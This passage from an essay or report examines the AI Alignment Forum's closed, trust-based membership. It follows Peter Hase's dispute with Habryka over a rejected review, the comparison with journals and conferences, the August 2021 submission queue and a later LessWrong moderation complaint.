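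Habryka told him that it was not. He thought the review was great, but would want more highly relevant papers or very good references. He added that he, and perhaps the other moderators, might have a blind spot about interpretability. He had not seen much of the work in that area, he said, because its researchers could publish in ordinary computer science journals more easily than people doing abstract work on the nature of agents. He thought the policy might well change, and that he would then "feel really silly" about having turned Hase down.

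This admission shows a weakness in relying on trust. If moderators invite people whose work they know, they are more likely to overlook specialists in subjects they don't follow. Those specialists may be best able to find mistakes in the forum's posts on those subjects.

### Reasons for keeping the forum closed

Habryka said that before the launch the team had asked researchers what they wanted, and almost all said they would not take part in an open online forum because the quality of such forums was so low. He thought the closed membership was nearly the whole point for these researchers. It also made people more comfortable sharing links to posts, because they could assume a colleague who followed one would find good comments. Habryka did not say how many researchers the team had asked, or whether they included people who were likely to be left out.

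He also defended the high bar by arguing that members act as curators. He compared membership to editing a journal or serving on a conference committee, roles that he said are also hard for outsiders to get and are filled in ways that are even harder to understand. Hase called this a "huge shift" in how he thought of membership and urged the team to explain it on the site.

The argument supports a high bar for promoting other people's work. It is a weaker reason for the same bar on commenting, since a forum could let people comment freely without letting them promote. The Alignment Forum itself had divided these powers at some point. In an undated thread, an administrator listed eight people who could move posts from LessWrong, while any member could move comments.

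Habryka also argued that people without membership were not shut out of the discussion, because anyone could comment on LessWrong and get an answer immediately. In his view, the connection to LessWrong also helped the Alignment Forum survive. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed because too few people visited them, whereas many of the researchers the team most wanted were already reading LessWrong. A completely separate site might lose those researchers, and it would need more programming and moderation from a team that was already "kind of swamped".

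Someone who had helped design the Alignment Forum gave a slightly different defence. It was hard to know in advance who would make a suitable member, so the designers had set a high standard and accepted that it would be opaque. They tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, hoping non-members would feel comfortable posting on LessWrong. The designer conceded that this was "obviously" not working very well.

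The designer still worried that if the forum opened to everyone and quality declined gradually, the team would have to take access away from people who already had it, which is much harder than granting it later. LessWrong's comments are some evidence against this fear, since anyone can write them and both the designer and Habryka thought they were fairly good. After reading more of the thread, the designer was "fairly swayed" that the forum should be more open in Hase's sense, but did not know how to do this without too much extra work.

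### Reasons for opening it

Hase objected to having to wait without knowing what the standard was or what he could do about a refusal, not to the standard being high. He called posting on LessWrong in the hope of promotion a "waiting-and-hoping game". A non-member could not tell whether any member had read a comment, what would have persuaded them to promote it, or whom to ask when nothing happened.

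Another non-member had the same difficulty in the undated thread. Someone had moved one of their posts to the Alignment Forum but not others that they considered more relevant. They didn't know whether every moderator had read the other posts and decided against them or whether nobody had looked. An administrator thought it more likely that nobody had looked, and someone who could promote posts admitted to doing so "pretty haphazardly".

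Promotion depended less on chance for comments, because the software automatically promoted a comment when a member replied to it on the Alignment Forum. The administrator had the impression that most promoted comments were there because a member wanted to answer them. If so, outsiders' objections reached the specialists mainly when a specialist chose to respond.

Hase also warned that a membership based so heavily on trust could look like an "old boys' club". The AI Alignment Forum's August 2021 FAQ does little to dispel that impression, since it describes the members as researchers at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, together with their collaborators. Outsiders who criticise research from one of these organisations may therefore need approval from its staff or their collaborators before they can comment freely. Nothing in the thread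 suggests that members used this power to keep critics out, but an outsider whose objection did not appear could not rule that out.

Some of Hase's concerns were about reputation. He had not wanted the review to appear only on LessWrong, because his academic colleagues would see it as a site about rationality. He imagined telling other researchers about a great forum for AI safety where they could take part only by posting on another community's site and hoping that someone noticed. He thought this would make AI safety seem even less respectable when, he said, candidates for professorships already avoided mentioning its long-term concerns for fear of losing job offers. LessWrong also gave prominence to essays by Scott Alexander, who had become controversial after coverage in the *New York Times*, and Hase feared that the association might politicise AI safety. Habryka agreed that this was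 a real risk, but the founders had discussed it at length and decided that the benefits of the connection outweighed the risk.

Hase suggested dividing the Alignment Forum into one channel for members and another for newcomers. Members could then find good contributions without leaving the forum, and newcomers would not have to use LessWrong. Habryka was willing to reconsider the relationship between the two sites if he could hire a dedicated team, but thought a big change was unlikely before then. He also believed that LessWrong's culture, despite its flaws, was healthy for alignment research.

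Opinion on the team later moved somewhat towards Hase's view that alignment researchers and rationalists were separate groups. In another undated thread, someone speaking for the site said that when the Alignment Forum began, almost everyone in the field had read Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. Because the field had grown, this person rather wished that alignment researchers had another forum. The team was considering renaming the Alignment Forum, closing it or starting a broader one. The Alignment Forum has continued under the same name.

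### A journal or a conversation at a conference

Much of the disagreement arose because people compared the forum with different parts of academic life. Habryka pointed out that academics hold most of their discussions in private, and that publishing a comment on a journal article is nearly impossible. By comparison, an academic could comment on LessWrong in minutes, and the team would usually promote the comment quickly.

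Hase replied that anyone can submit a paper to a conference and, if the organisers accept it, attend and join the discussion. He had found it easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference and talk about it with other researchers than to get his review onto the Alignment Forum. He wanted to be able to post and comment where the discussion was happening, without needing someone else's approval each time.

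Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought each description could be right. If the forum is like a journal or conference proceedings, its members-only submission rule makes it look far more closed than academia. If it is like the conversations researchers have at a conference, such as around a poster, it is unusually open, because those conversations are normally private. Shah added that conferences are less open than they seem, because even when reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, its author has to follow customs that only insiders know and that have little to do with quality.

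Shah did not expect these arguments to persuade academics. People who rarely visited the forum would not know that it was meant to resemble a conversation, and Hase's review was not conversational anyway, since a journal could have published something very similar.

When others kept using "closed" in different senses, Shah proposed asking separately who could read the discussion and who could write in it. He had always thought that the Alignment Forum made alignment research easier for the public to read. The thread persuaded him that the public could also contribute to it more easily than to academia. Until then, he had not thought of a LessWrong post as a submission to the Alignment Forum, because he hadn't known that anyone was carefully deciding which posts to promote. Newcomers were unlikely to know this if someone as familiar with the forum as Shah did not.

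Most objections are comments on someone else's work, so for a critic the more useful comparison is a conversation at a conference poster, where any attendee can question the researcher directly. On the Alignment Forum in early 2021, a researcher saw a non-member's question only if they also read LessWrong or someone promoted the question to the Forum.

The site's design made this harder to discover. Steven Byrnes, who posted on the Alignment Forum, asked what happened when a non-member used the comment box shown to logged-out visitors. Habryka found that the site asked them to log in and then removed the box, with no obvious way to recover their text. He called this a terrible experience and promised to fix it. Byrnes had been planning to end some of his posts with his email address and a link to the LessWrong copy, so outsiders would know how to respond.

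One participant had little sympathy for people who were confused, because the FAQ was permanently at the top of the forum's front page. A member who had read many posts on the forum replied that they had never noticed it, and that the site should explain the rules when someone tries to comment. The AI Alignment Forum now shows non-members a notice that does roughly this.

### The argument over queues and trial periods

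Hase suggested trial periods, in which newcomers could post for a limited time before a decision on whether to keep them. Habryka said that almost everyone the team had consulted expected people who failed a trial to be disappointed or angry, however clearly the team warned them. He had felt the same way after internships that he knew were unlikely to lead to a job. Trials would also take a lot of work, and anyone who failed would lose access to the discussion.

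Hase asked whether that was any worse than never having had a trial, since outsiders already had no direct access. He admitted he instinctively suspected that a community unwilling to hold trials was either too unhealthy to grow or did not want to, but accepted that neither was necessarily true of this one.

Habryka objected to a review queue mainly because authors would have to wait for a response, which they did not have to do when posting on LessWrong. He also thought the team could not explain every decision, and he expected unexplained rejections to make people feel angrier and more powerless than they already did.

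Hase thought the last point was backwards. The existing system already left people out without giving a reason, so anyone who would be angry about a one-sentence explanation ought to be angrier about getting none. He could not see how the forum would be worse off, as long as the team made clear that it would provide only one sentence.

The two men were partly talking about different systems. Habryka had been describing a queue that hid a submission from both sites until a moderator approved it. In his next reply he sketched one that published each submission on LessWrong immediately and showed only its author a label marking it as not yet reviewed by the Alignment Forum.

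That August, the team adopted nearly the same system, which suggests that the discussion helped shape the design. But the team does not seem to have said that Hase's complaint caused the change. Its FAQ does not mention the dispute, and Habryka had said in the thread that he had been considering a queue "for a while".

| Complaint in the thread | Position after August 2021 |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can't ask for a decision | They can submit directly to the Alignment Forum |
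| They don't know how long to wait or why they were refused | The forum promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence if it says no |
| Authors in a queue get no response | People can reply and vote on LessWrong during the wait |
| Nobody explains how to become a member | The FAQ describes the usual route, without examples or an acceptance rate |
| Membership depends on personal trust | It still does |
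| Academics have to use a rationality forum | Every submission still appears on LessWrong |

The last complaint may even have become harder to avoid, since rejected submissions stay on LessWrong. Habryka had considered letting people choose to appear on the Alignment Forum or nowhere, but thought it would be messy and complicated. He had also acknowledged that promotion through LessWrong worked much worse for people who saw little value in posting there, and had called Hase a good example. The queue gave these people a deadline and a reason, but their rejected posts still went to an audience they had not wanted.

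### A later complaint about gatekeeping

A newcomer later accused LessWrong of gatekeeping in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The newcomer had proposed a life-based metric for aligning AI and wanted people to look for ways it might fail, but LessWrong's moderators would not publish the proposal as a first post. The newcomer contacted them through the chat button, exchanged private messages with a moderator, sent an email, and finally raised the matter in LessWrong's open thread. LessWrong then banned the newcomer.

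The author argued that moderators who turn away unfamiliar people create an echo chamber and lose the benefits of diversity. The author also found the feedback contradictory. They heard that the first version was too simple, added detail, and then heard that the revision was too complex. They believed the moderators wanted a simpler post on another subject first, but the author had no interest in writing one just to unlock the account.

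The moderators do not seem to have published their side of the ban. According to two remarks that the author quoted, a moderator had a policy of not reading the post "in enough detail to make the call", and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first contribution. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a general announcement that does not concern this person, the LessWrong team told users to expect heavier moderation, especially of newcomers, while it considered which contributions were making the site better. A moderator who has to screen many such posts can't read each one closely enough to tell whether a badly written proposal contains a good idea.

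Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the moderators some support. One called the rejected post scattered and very hard to follow, and another, who had skimmed it, found it confusing. The author thanked the first reader for the honest feedback, agreed that the paragraphs could be better ordered, and said they would have revised the post if the moderators had told them the same.

This dispute was about getting a first post onto LessWrong, a much lower bar than the one Hase failed to meet, and it is weak evidence that the site excludes good criticism. However, the author's response supports Hase's point about explanations, because one blunt sentence from a stranger helped them more than the exchange with the moderators did.
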